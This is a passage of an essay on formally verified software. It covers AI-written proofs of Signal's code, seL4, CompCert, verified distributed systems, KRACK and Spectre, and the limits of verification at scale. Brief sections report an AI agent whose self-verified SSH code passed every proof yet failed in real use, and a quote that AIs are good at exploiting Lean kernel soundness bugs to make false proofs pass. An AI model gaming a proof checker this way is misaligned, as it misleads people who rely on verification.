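Five people directed the agents, and the work took four weeks. One reader of Schneier's blog asked who would read six million lines, much as De Millo and colleagues had asked about a 20,000-line proof in 1979. The kernel checks those lines, so people have to read only the trusted base, which includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. If the five had divided those 26,000 lines equally and done nothing else, each would have read about 260 lines per working day.

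The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of it for people to look at again. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines, it is about 65,000 lines, more than the whole trusted base. This saved a lot of time, as the company says, but people were relying on AI to choose what they should read. A bad choice could leave a misleading definition unnoticed if the people who reviewed the specifications had also missed it, though the kernel would still reject any invalid proof.

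The careful reading by experts that De Millo and colleagues valued can also miss mistakes. Antipov reports that during the project, the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier scholarly analysis of the Double Ratchet. These were in the analysis, not in Signal's code.

### Putting two old bugs back

The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal that it covered. This could mean that the code is sound, or that the specification is too weak to exclude real bugs. To help tell which, the team took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago and reintroduced each in a separate test version of the program. One made the program save an unsafe session state (the stored keys and other data needed to continue a conversation). The other broke the check of a public key when two devices reconnected. Without such a check, a device might accept an attacker's key as a friend's.

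In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the program was insecure. This is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents had missed a lemma. A security theorem has the form

for every attacker A: A cannot break the guarantee.

Its negation is

there is an attacker A who can break the guarantee.

The usual way to prove the negation is to construct an attack and show that it works. Lean's kernel can then check that proof as strictly as a proof of security. A checked proof is more valuable for a breach of secrecy than for a crash, because the breach may have no visible effect when the program runs.

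The experiment also shows that the violated theorems did not depend on an impossible assumption, because such an assumption would have made them true of the faulty programs too.

This was in effect mutation testing of the specification with two mutants. Real bugs make better mutants than randomly changed operators, but there were only two, and the team knew in advance what it was looking for. EconoTimes reports that each bug violated a symbolic theorem, so the experiment provides less evidence about the computational theorems.

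### Responses from Signal and from cryptographers

Signal staff gave Chaudhuri and colleagues feedback on the method. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the privacy the code provides. Signal benefits from good news about its software, but its engineers know the code well enough to notice if a theorem didn't address what matters for security.

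Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer with no part in the project, wrote that it "seems like a good thing" and left the description to others. His comment is an endorsement of the idea and doesn't review the proofs. Google has released the specifications and proofs, so other cryptographers can examine the 26,000 trusted lines.

Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. According to VPNLab, Google describes the approach as computationally demanding. Google has not published the cost.

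### What lies outside the proofs

The verified program is a small command-line tool, built for the project and linked with libsignal. It sets up a session between two users and exchanges messages. The ten theorems do not cover the rest of libsignal, group chats, accounts with several devices, or the Android and iPhone apps. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the results to hold for the apps if the apps run the protocol code unchanged, but a phone app contains a different compiled version of that code, and nobody has proved anything about it.

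The results extend even less to other messengers, because the proofs are about Signal's own code. WhatsApp, Google Messages and Messenger use versions of the Signal protocol, and some news coverage presented the proofs as covering WhatsApp too. But Antipov cites a separate 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web.

The proofs also exclude key generation. If a faulty generator could produce only a million different keys, an attacker could try them all, and the theorems about the rest of the program would still be true. The proofs exclude side channels too, which are leaks through physical effects such as timing or power use. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. A forger who can measure the delay can find the first byte in at most 256 attempts, then the second, and so on,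 for a total of at most 4,096. Guessing the whole code at once could take 2¹²⁸ attempts. A version that always checks all 16 bytes gives the same answers, so a proof that ignores timing does not distinguish between them.

The assumptions about cryptographic primitives are that each function is as hard to break as people believe and that the code computes it correctly. AI is making progress on proving the second, though such proofs can't show how hard a function is to break. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified curve25519-dalek without changing its executable code. Signal uses this library for elliptic-curve arithmetic. Given the top-level specifications and a trusted library of facts about arithmetic, the work took hours. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special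 processor instructions.

A security theorem can also be true of a program that does not work. For example, a messenger that never sends anything keeps every message secret. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a less obvious case, in which an AI agent wrote and verified its own implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The agent swapped two fields in the calculation that derives the encryption keys. Every proof passed and the handshake with OpenSSH, the standard implementation, succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. A key derived with the fields swapped can be just as secret, but the other side derives a different key. After years of everyday use, libsignal is unlikely to contain such a mistake. An AI that generated a new messenger from security properties alone could easily make it, so the specification would also have to define the exact format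 of every message, or someone would have to test the program against existing software.

The authentication theorem ties a message to a cryptographic key, not to a person, which users may not expect. If Alice accepts an impostor's key as Bob's at the start, the protocol will protect her conversation with the impostor. In August, Signal added an automatic check of users' keys to address this problem, but the proofs do not cover that check. They also do not cover linking extra devices to an account, which attackers can abuse to read messages without breaking the encryption.

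## The record of verified software in use

The proofs about Signal's code are less than a month old, so nobody can know yet how well they will hold up. But some hand-verified programs have been in use for more than a decade, and researchers have searched several of them hard for bugs.

### The first proof of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof of functional correctness for its roughly 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into general tools and libraries.

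The proof compares the C program with a shorter specification of what every kernel call should do. A relation R defines when a state s of the program corresponds to a state σ of the specification. The developers proved that if R(s, σ) holds, then

for every step of the program from s to s′, the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

Repeating the argument shows that the program never does anything the specification does not allow, however long it runs. Most of the work went into invariants, and the developers proved more than 150 of them. One is that every forward link in a two-way list has a matching link back. Kernel code often breaks such a rule briefly while updating a list, so the proof has to show that the rule holds again afterwards.

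Proving the kernel correct also exposed bugs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, counts 160 in the C code, or about 18 per thousand lines. Testing and student projects found 16 of these before verification of the C code began in earnest, and verification found the other 144. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the programmers had worked from a detailed design that was already verified. Verifying that design had led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which concerned bugs, such as missing checks on what a user program passes to the kernel.

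AI can find bugs in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes.

### Other processors, and two crashes

A proof about one version of a kernel does not automatically cover the next. As seL4 gained features and moved to new processors, its developers extended the proofs from 200,000 lines in 2009 to more than a million by 2022 (Andronick, 2022, *The seL4 Verification Journey*). Coverage still varies, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*. In the table, integrity means that no program can change data without permission, and confidentiality means that no program can learn it without permission. Hypervisor mode lets the kernel run whole operating systems as guests.

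| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled code matches the C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, Sabre Lite board | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit ARM, hypervisor mode | Proved | – | – | – |
| 64-bit ARM | Proved | In progress | In progress | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved | – |
| 64-bit x86, no hypervisor mode | Proved | – | – | – |

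seL4 (2025) describes a crash on x86 processors in hypervisor mode, a configuration that no proof covers. The kernel kept incorrect records of its virtual processors, and a program with certain permissions could crash the whole system by creating several of them from the same block of memory. The bug was present from version 4.0.0 until the developers fixed it in version 14.0.0. It was an ordinary programming mistake in the kernel's logic, the kind that a proof of functional correctness rules out.

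The other crash affected verified configurations too. On 32-bit ARM, a program could ask the kernel to perform maintenance on the cache (the processor's fast store of recently used data) for a page of memory that was no longer mapped to an address. The kernel didn't check for this, so the operation caused a fault that crashed the system. According to seL4, the proof did not exclude this bug because it assumes that cache maintenance works correctly. The developers had stated this assumption in 2009 and relied on ordinary testing for those operations.

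AI is now helping to search unverified code for problems. For seL4 version 17.0.0, the developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and audited code that the proofs leave out in verified ones. They thank Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

### The helicopter trials

seL4 has also faced professional attackers. In 2013 a "red team" hired by DARPA broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous Boeing helicopter that then ran conventional software. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by seL4's developers.

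Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which handles communication with the ground and the camera. They first ran the entire old system as a guest on seL4, which added no security by itself. Next they split it into compartments that could exchange only certain messages. Finally they replaced the communication, cryptography and mission management parts with new ones written in Ivory, a language that prevents many common errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own compartment.

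In February 2017 the red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter in flight. They had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera compartment. The team compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. The article mentions one safety pilot on board, while DARPA mentions two test pilots.

The theorems covered only the kernel and parts of the system's configuration. The networking code was ordinary C, and the argument from the theorems to the helicopter's security was informal. The trial also can't show how much the proof contributed, because the engineers changed the software's architecture at the same time. An unverified microkernel with the same compartments might have stopped this attack too.

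Isolation cannot prevent a compromised part from sending false data through a permitted channel, so the mission manager has to check whatever the camera compartment sends. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack as a threat to drones built this way.

### CompCert and the compiler study

Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can run the same tests on verified and unverified ones. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does, provided the C language defines what the program should do. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

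Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including CompCert, with random programs generated by Csmith. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM. At least 124 of these were in the middle end, the part that rewrites a program to make it faster. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, although they used about six years of processor time to test the compiler.

They did find bugs in other parts of CompCert. One affected this function:

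```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression "1 && x" is 0 if x is 0, and 1 otherwise. Since −1 is less than both, the function should always return 1, but the code CompCert compiled returned 0. A compiler that treats the comparison as unsigned would make this mistake, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which prepares the program for the verified stages and had not been proved correct.

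Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated code that put the number −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which cannot hold anything below −32,768, a limit the model had left out. The assembler, the program that processes the compiler's output, rejected the number, so users would have got an error message rather than a faulty program.

CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find a miscompiled program.

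This is strong evidence that the proof worked, but Csmith did not test everything. For example, its programs at the time contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so there are fewer places where bugs could occur.

Ordinary testing also achieved a great deal. The share of random programs that crashed LLVM fell from 4.6% in version 1.9 to 0.002% in version 2.8, partly because developers fixed bugs that Csmith had found. *We have a Csmith-proof framework* (2011) describes how the developers of Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C code, fixed their software until Csmith found nothing more. It calls this state "a moving target". Parts of Frama-C had reached it once before, but two weeks later an improved Csmith found new problems in them. CompCert's middle end had needed no such rounds of repair.

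### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps data consistent across several computers even if some crash or messages get lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs. They read the code, wrote test cases and used a fuzzer that simulated faults such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes.

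| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linking code had no proofs, and most of its bugs arose because it did not behave as the verified part assumed. Verdi, for instance, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also separated commands with line breaks but did not guard against line breaks inside a user's text, so one request could insert several commands. Nine of the 11 bugs in this group could make servers crash or hang.

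One of Verdi's bugs involved code that Rocq had generated from the verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed its missing entries used up the memory reserved for function calls, and the program crashed. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover how much of this memory the function would need. As with the overflow in binary search, the bug arose from a difference between the mathematical model and the real machine.

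The bugs in the verification tools were more alarming because they could make unverified code look verified. IronFleet's build program read only the first message in the verifier's report and missed a later message about the prover crashing. So when the prover crashed, the build program accepted any code, even code that asserted "false". The prover did crash in the version IronFleet's developers distributed, because they had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

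IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. If the network delivers "withdraw 50" twice, a system without this property may take out 100. IronFleet's code guarded against repeats, but Fonseca and colleagues removed the guard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a check in a sample program repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check could never fail.

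Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none. They reason that a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found protocol bugs in all of them.

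Only 12 of the 555 reports in the sample (about 2%) were protocol bugs. Another 390 (70%) concerned data storage on individual machines and management tools, which the verified prototypes had mostly left out or left unproved. Verifying only the protocols of these four systems would therefore have prevented few of the reported bugs, although a protocol bug can be very serious.

### KRACK and Spectre

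Proofs about designs can miss problems in the same way. WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, begins each connection with a handshake in which the device and the router agree on a key. Researchers published a security proof for this handshake in 2005, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could read some of the traffic with a method they called KRACK.

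When the router's third message arrives, the device installs the key and starts counting packets from the beginning. If the router gets no reply, it sends the message again. An attacker who blocks the reply can make the device install the same key a second time and restart its count. This matters because the device encrypts packet number i by combining it with a string of bits computed from the key k and the number i:

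c = m ⊕ S(k, i),

where m is the packet, c is its encrypted form and ⊕ adds bits without carrying. If two packets use the same k and i, combining their encrypted forms cancels out S(k, i), just as subtraction removes a secret number that a program has used twice. An attacker who can guess one packet can then read the other.

KRACK did not contradict the proof that the key stays secret, because the attacker never learns the key. The proof did not describe when a device installs the key or what happens to the packet count. Users wanted private traffic, and the proof covered only part of what that requires. The fix stopped devices from reinstalling a key they were already using.

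Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a gap between programs' formal models and real processors. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
if x < size:
    y = b[a[x] * 64]
```

A proof can show that a program never reads beyond the end of array a, because the program checks the index x first. But to save time, a modern processor guesses the result of the check and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor reads a secret byte at a[x], beyond the end of the array, and uses it to choose which part of array b to load into its cache. It then discards the value it read from b, but that part of b stays in the cache. An attacker can work out the secret byte by measuring how quickly the program can later read different parts of b.

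The usual mathematical model leaves out the cache and speculative execution, so a proof can be correct about the model without ruling out the leak. The leak changes no data, so it does not affect seL4's proofs of functional correctness and integrity. seL4's confidentiality proof never covered timing, and the seL4 project acknowledges that its hardware model does not include every channel through which information can leak. Researchers have since evaluated ways for the kernel to block timing leaks and are formalising what it would mean for these methods to work, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

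### Bugs in AI-verified software and in Lean

Software verified by AI is too new to have a long record. In one early test, a weekend of fuzzing exposed two bugs connected with the AI-written Lean version of zlib, neither of them in the verified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that the agent doing the fuzzing received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not give up on finding bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib.

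The lack of memory faults in that code may have little to do with the theorems, because Lean normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside an array, whether or not anyone has proved anything else about the program. The main theorem was that decompression recovers the original data, and looking for crashes is a poor test of that.

AI tools are also finding problems in the software on which AI-written proofs depend. Trail of Bits found the mismatch in Lean's text operation while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The mismatch could affect a verified program even if its proof does not use compiled code, because the theorem would be about the logical definition while users would run the compiled version. Lean's developers fixed the associated memory fault within about three hours and the mismatch itself within five days.

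The flaw that Lean's developers repaired in July was in the kernel. It came to light when Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that this proof depended on no axioms, so the usual check for suspicious proofs did not catch it.

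A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger the flaw, since triggering it takes a malicious program running inside Lean and two expressions designed to have the same numerical fingerprint. The danger is greater when a project imports code from strangers. According to Brossard, de Moura expects false proofs like this to keep appearing because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for critical security work to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel.

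### Verified code at Amazon

Amazon's verified code runs on a much larger scale than the research prototypes. Its cloud business checks about a billion requests a second for the necessary permission. In 2024 the company replaced the program that makes these checks with one its engineers had spent four years writing and verifying in Dafny. The new program had to make the same decisions as the old one. The engineers reported that the switch caused no incidents and that the new program was three times as fast.

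For Cedar, a newer language for writing permission rules, Amazon proves theorems about a model and uses random tests to compare the model with the production code. Its engineers reported finding four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through testing. The tests covered more of the software than the proofs did, so these numbers don't show which method is better at finding bugs. Both accounts come from the company, and outsiders cannot examine its internal record of failures.

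### The lack of a control group

On a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that the study of distributed systems made the wrong comparison. He asked, "Given X resources, which technique produces the most reliable software?" To answer this, researchers would have to give similar teams the same task and budget, have some write proofs and others write tests, and then search all the results equally hard for bugs. None of these cases is such an experiment. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare bug counts between the verified and unverified systems because the unverified ones had far more features and users.

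People who verify software also tend to be unusually careful programmers working on unusually small programs. Some of the reliability of seL4 or CompCert may come from this rather than from the proofs. The two crashes in seL4 partly control for skill, since the same project produced the verified and unverified configurations, but two bugs are too few to support a general conclusion. Csmith provides the best control because it put all the compilers through the same kind of test, though the teams and the compilers differed.

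Both main studies looked for bugs in the kinds of code that the proofs covered. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to test the middle end of compilers, the part that CompCert's developers had verified, and Fonseca and colleagues deliberately searched for protocol bugs. If they had looked mainly where there were no proofs, they would have found bugs mainly there, whether or not the proofs worked. Scrutiny of the unverified distributed systems varied far more. Cassandra, a database, accounted for 387 of the 555 reports and LogCabin for only 23, which may partly reflect how many people used each system and how much code it had.

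## How far the results extend to very complex systems

Chrome has about 50 million lines of code and Linux about 40 million, while seL4 has about 10,000. In systems as large as Chrome and Linux, parts interact and run at the same time, and requirements keep changing. These systems also depend on people and on the physical world, and some contain neural networks, whose task nobody can define exactly. Any of these differences from a library could keep the results for libraries from carrying over.

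### Size

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, mainly from data on seL4, that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. If a program of L lines took P person-years to verify, one of n lines would take

P × (n / L)².

seL4's developers think a similar proof could take 8 person-years. Linux is 4,000 times as long, so its proof would take 16 million times as much work, or 128 million person-years. But if programmers could divide Linux into 4,000 independent pieces the size of seL4, the same formula would give 32,000 person-years.

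AI-written proofs from this autumn don't fit the square law well. The Signal proofs cover about eight times as many instructions as the 18,000-instruction program in Anthropic's project, so under the law they should have about eight times as many lines of proof per instruction. They have only 1.4 times as many, and they establish a stronger property. Two projects are too few to establish a trend, though, and lines of proof are only a rough measure of effort. Anthropic's 180 million lines consist of many separate proofs, so they don't show that an AI can manage a single proof of that length.

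AI systems used to fail at long proofs for another reason. Systems that choose one proof step at a time accumulate errors, according to *RAIN* (2026), which presents an agent for writing Rocq proofs across whole repositories. In November 2025, the agent in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) proved 30.9% of the lemmas it received from program verification. Eight months later, Claude Code proved every lemma in the core of Iris. The lemmas were different, but the improvement suggests that an AI can handle a long proof if someone has divided it well. Length alone is therefore a weak reason to doubt that the results extend to very complex systems. Dividing the proof is harder, and Vero's agents often failed to find the invariants that several specifications shared.

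### Interaction between parts

If a system has k components, each with s possible states, the whole system has up to

sᵏ

joint states. Ten components with ten states each have 10 billion, which a computer that checks a billion a second can get through in ten seconds. Twenty such components have 10²⁰, and the same computer would need about 3,200 years. If the components never affected one another, it could check them separately and would have only 200 states to examine. Interaction makes the combinations matter, because a bug may appear only when one component is in its seventh state and another is in its second.

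Frederick Brooks had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM before he wrote *No Silver Bullet* (1987). In it, he blamed much of software's unreliability on the difficulty of enumerating a program's states. He distinguished accidental difficulties, which come from the tools of the day, from essential ones, which are part of the software itself. He considered complexity essential and thought it grew much faster than a program's size.

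A modular proof avoids the enumeration. Each component gets a contract, made up of a precondition that it may assume and a postcondition that it guarantees. The proof then relies on this rule:

if A guarantees Q whenever P holds, and B guarantees R whenever Q holds, then A and B together guarantee R whenever P holds.

Suppose a sensor guarantees temperatures from −50 to 150 °C. A converter multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, so it guarantees results from −58 to 302 °F. A display assumes numbers from −99 to 999. Each guarantee fits the next component's assumption, so the whole chain works. A chain of twenty components needs twenty proofs and nineteen comparisons between neighbors, no matter how many combined states it has. If someone installs a sensor that goes up to 600 °C, the converter can produce 1,112, and the comparison with the display's assumption fails before anyone runs the system.

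The Ariane 5 rocket lacked a check like this. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* recounts that its guidance software came from Ariane 4. On the first flight, in June 1996, the main and backup computers both received a value too large for a 16-bit field in the software. Both shut down, as their designers had intended for such an error, and the rocket broke up. If the software's contract had stated the range of values it could accept, an attempted proof for Ariane 5 would have failed at that requirement.

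Contracts must include everything that other components rely on. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in English units and another expected metric ones. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, but a contract that requires only "a number" would allow this mismatch. Components also must not affect each other in ways that the contracts don't mention, for example by overwriting each other's memory or using up memory that both need.

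Reasoning about components that depend on each other requires more care. Suppose each of two components, A and B, keeps its outputs positive as long as the other's outputs so far have been positive. If both start out positive, neither can be the first to produce a non-positive output, so both stay positive forever. This reasoning fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If A replies once B has replied, and B replies once A has, both can satisfy their contracts without ever replying.

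AI can write contracts, but a faulty contract can cause errors in every proof or judgment that relies on it. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model summarises each function in English and then uses the summaries to judge memory safety. On one set of test programs, the summaries reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positives from 153 to 96, and there were no false negatives with or without them. With a smaller Qwen model, false positives rose from 63 to 137, although false negatives fell from 44 to 31. The paper warns that combining faulty summaries can amplify their errors. If the contracts were formal, a proof checker would reject any that the function's code did not meet.

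### Concurrency and distribution

When two threads each take n steps, the computer can interleave the steps in

(2n)! / (n!)²

different orders. For ten steps each there are 184,756 orders, and for twenty steps each there are about 138 billion. Some of the orders can be wrong even if each thread is correct on its own. Suppose two threads each add 50 to a balance of 100. If both read 100 before either writes, both write 150, and one deposit disappears.

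Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The proof then uses the invariant that whenever no thread holds the lock, the balance equals the starting amount plus all completed deposits. A thread may assume the invariant when it takes the lock and must restore it before releasing the lock. Each thread needs only one proof, no matter how many orders the threads' steps can run in.

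Iris is a framework for reasoning about the properties researchers want of concurrent systems, and AI can now write proofs in it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is therefore too pessimistic in its general claim that researchers lack such frameworks, which it gives as the reason the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. But the no-crash proofs for open-source libraries assumed a single thread, and nobody has yet shown that an AI can verify a large multithreaded program from scratch.

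In distributed systems, messages can also arrive late, twice or not at all. Researchers who searched verified distributed systems for bugs found them only outside the verified protocols. One response is to have an AI derive a formal model from the production code. In 2025, an engineer used GitHub Copilot to try this on one feature of Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. OpenAI's o3 wrote an eight-step plan, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried it out, given only the feature's name and the relevant directory.

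Claude's first TLA+ model had more than ten invariants, but it left out the feature's use of etags, which are version labels that let a server reject a change if the data has changed since the sender read it. The engineer noticed this and asked Claude to investigate. A model checker, which explores the possible states of a small version of the system, then found a way to violate the main safety invariant. Claude also searched the code's history and found a locking mechanism that the TLA+ model had left out.

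The work exposed a bug that tests and code reviews had missed. Azure's servers use a protocol called Paxos to agree on which of them is the leader. A server that had just been replaced as leader could delete a piece of data while its successor was adding a reference to it, leaving the reference pointing to nothing.

This example covers one feature, described by an engineer who had written TLA+ models for a decade and knew what to look for. The models in SysMoBench show that a polished specification can describe the textbook protocol instead of the real system. This mismatch matters less for finding bugs, because engineers can check a suspected bug against the code. To conclude that there are no bugs, they would need a model that leaves out nothing relevant.

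### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system can be unsafe even if every component meets its requirements, because the components can interact dangerously. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999.

The lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect contact. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. For one leg, the logic was roughly this:

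```
every 10 milliseconds:
    last = current
    current = sensor reading
    if last and current:                 touched = true
    if touched and healthy and enabled:  stop the engines

on reaching 40 metres:
    if last and current:                 healthy = false
    enabled = true
```

At the start, "healthy" is true, and "touched" and "enabled" are false. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal contact. In two later tests on a similar lander, these false signals lasted from 7.3 to 26.5 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, so "touched" becomes true, and nothing changes it back. At 40 metres the sensor is reading correctly again, so "healthy" stays true, and the engines stop at the next reading.

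At that point the lander is falling at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so the lander reaches the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

compared with a planned 2.4. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, calls this the most probable cause of the loss. There were no data from the descent to confirm it. The engineers working on the next lander fixed the fault with one line, which set "touched" to false before each comparison.

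Leveson writes that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified, while JPL's report says that the software "was not properly implemented". The disagreement depends on which document counts as the specification. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited using the sensor data above 12 metres, a limit later changed to 40 metres. JPL found that this prohibition was missing from the specification given to the programmers. A proof that the code met the programmers' specification could therefore have succeeded.

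Suppose someone had instead tried to prove this statement:

whenever the engines stop, the last two readings of some sensor both signalled contact.

The proof would have failed, because "touched" can stay true long after the signal has ended. The statement covers every possible sequence of readings, so nobody would have needed to think of the unfolding legs. Leveson's argument is therefore stronger against proving components separately than against proving that they work together. A proof about the whole landing would also need a correct model of the engines, the legs and the ground.

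Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents and found that in most of them the hardware or software components had met their specifications. She chose accidents that involved software, so the study can't show how common such cases are.

Formal methods can find conflicts between safety rules, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. Leveson gives the example of a train whose doors must not open unless it has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. A solver could quickly find that no program can follow both rules if the train catches fire in a tunnel.

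### Programs that change the world they describe

In 1980 the computer scientist Meir Lehman divided programs into three types, which helps to explain which programs suit verification. A specification completely defines what an S-program must do, such as sorting. A P-program approximately solves a real-world problem, such as forecasting the weather. An E-program carries out a human activity and becomes part of the world it models. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's article, quotes his warning that an E-program may be "formally correct but useless".

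A navigation app is an E-program. Suppose 2,000 drivers can choose between a main road that always takes 20 minutes and a side road that takes 10 + n/100 minutes when n cars use it. The app is proven to recommend whichever road is faster at the moment. The side road is empty, so the app sends everyone there, and the journey takes 30 minutes. If half the drivers had taken each road, everyone would have arrived in 20 minutes. The proof is still valid, but the app's recommendations changed the traffic they were based on.

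Lehman concluded that P-programs and E-programs need continual change to stay useful. A commenter on the summary objects that his data would be too small to take seriously today, though few programmers would dispute that requirements change. Lehman also thought that people could always divide P-programs and E-programs into modules that were all S-programs. If so, an AI could in principle verify every module of an air traffic control system, but the proofs would not show whether the whole system did what people needed.

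Brooks reached a similar conclusion about labour. If a share a of the work of making software is accidental, a tool that removes all of it speeds up the work by a factor of

1 / (1 − a).

A tenfold gain requires a to be at least 0.9, and Brooks doubted that it was. He believed that most of the work lay in deciding exactly what to build. He also objected that verification took too much work, but this is no longer true for many programs. His main objection to verification, that even perfect verification could show only that a program met its specification, has held up better. In SWE-Proof, the agent could nearly always verify a repair against a specification it had written itself, but this did not raise its success rate.

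AI may also help with the essential part, which Brooks did not expect. He thought that clients could not completely specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it, and he recommended building quick prototypes. AI reduces the work of building prototypes, so people can discover what they want before anyone writes proofs.

Modular proofs limit how much must be proved again after a change. If programmers change the code of one component but not its contract, only that component needs a new proof. If the contract changes too, they must also recheck every component that relies on it. An AI can do much of this work, but the evidence so far comes mostly from individual projects, and Vero did not test maintenance.

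### Narrow properties, small cores and shared specifications

Verification can also help if it proves only a narrow property of an entire large system, such as memory safety. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. The memory-safety requirement stays the same when a program gains new features, although its proof may need repair. The evidence for this approach comes from the 123 open-source libraries. Nobody has published such a proof for an entire web browser.

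Another approach is to verify a small core through which every dangerous action must pass. Suppose a hospital pump runs a million lines of software, but only this part can operate the motor:

```
if dose >= 0 and given + dose <= limit:
    deliver(dose)
    given = given + dose
```

The invariant is that the amount given never exceeds the limit. It holds at the start, when the amount is 0, and the condition preserves it at every delivery. The rest of the software can request anything without breaking it. Without the check that the dose is not negative, a faulty request for −5 could lower the recorded total and allow an overdose later. Even with these checks, the core can't ensure that the patient gets enough medicine.

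The best practical evidence for small cores comes from the helicopter trial with seL4, although it could not separate the effect of the proof from that of the new architecture. Other candidates, such as Firecracker (about 50,000 lines) and KVM (about 150,000), are larger than seL4 but far smaller than a browser. Both keep customers' programs apart in cloud data centres.

Communications of the ACM's *It’s the Specification, Stupid!* proposes shared specifications for software that many systems use, such as operating systems, databases and cryptographic libraries, so that each project doesn't have to write its own. Judging from experience with verification, the article estimates that eight to ten such specifications, designed to fit together, would take 100 to 120 person-years. Specifications already exist for RISC-V, seL4 and WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers, but the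 article acknowledges that there are too few compatible ones to build real applications from.

### Neural networks and guaranteed safe AI

A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no exact specification, because nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. People can still prove narrower statements about it. Suppose a tiny network reports a pedestrian if

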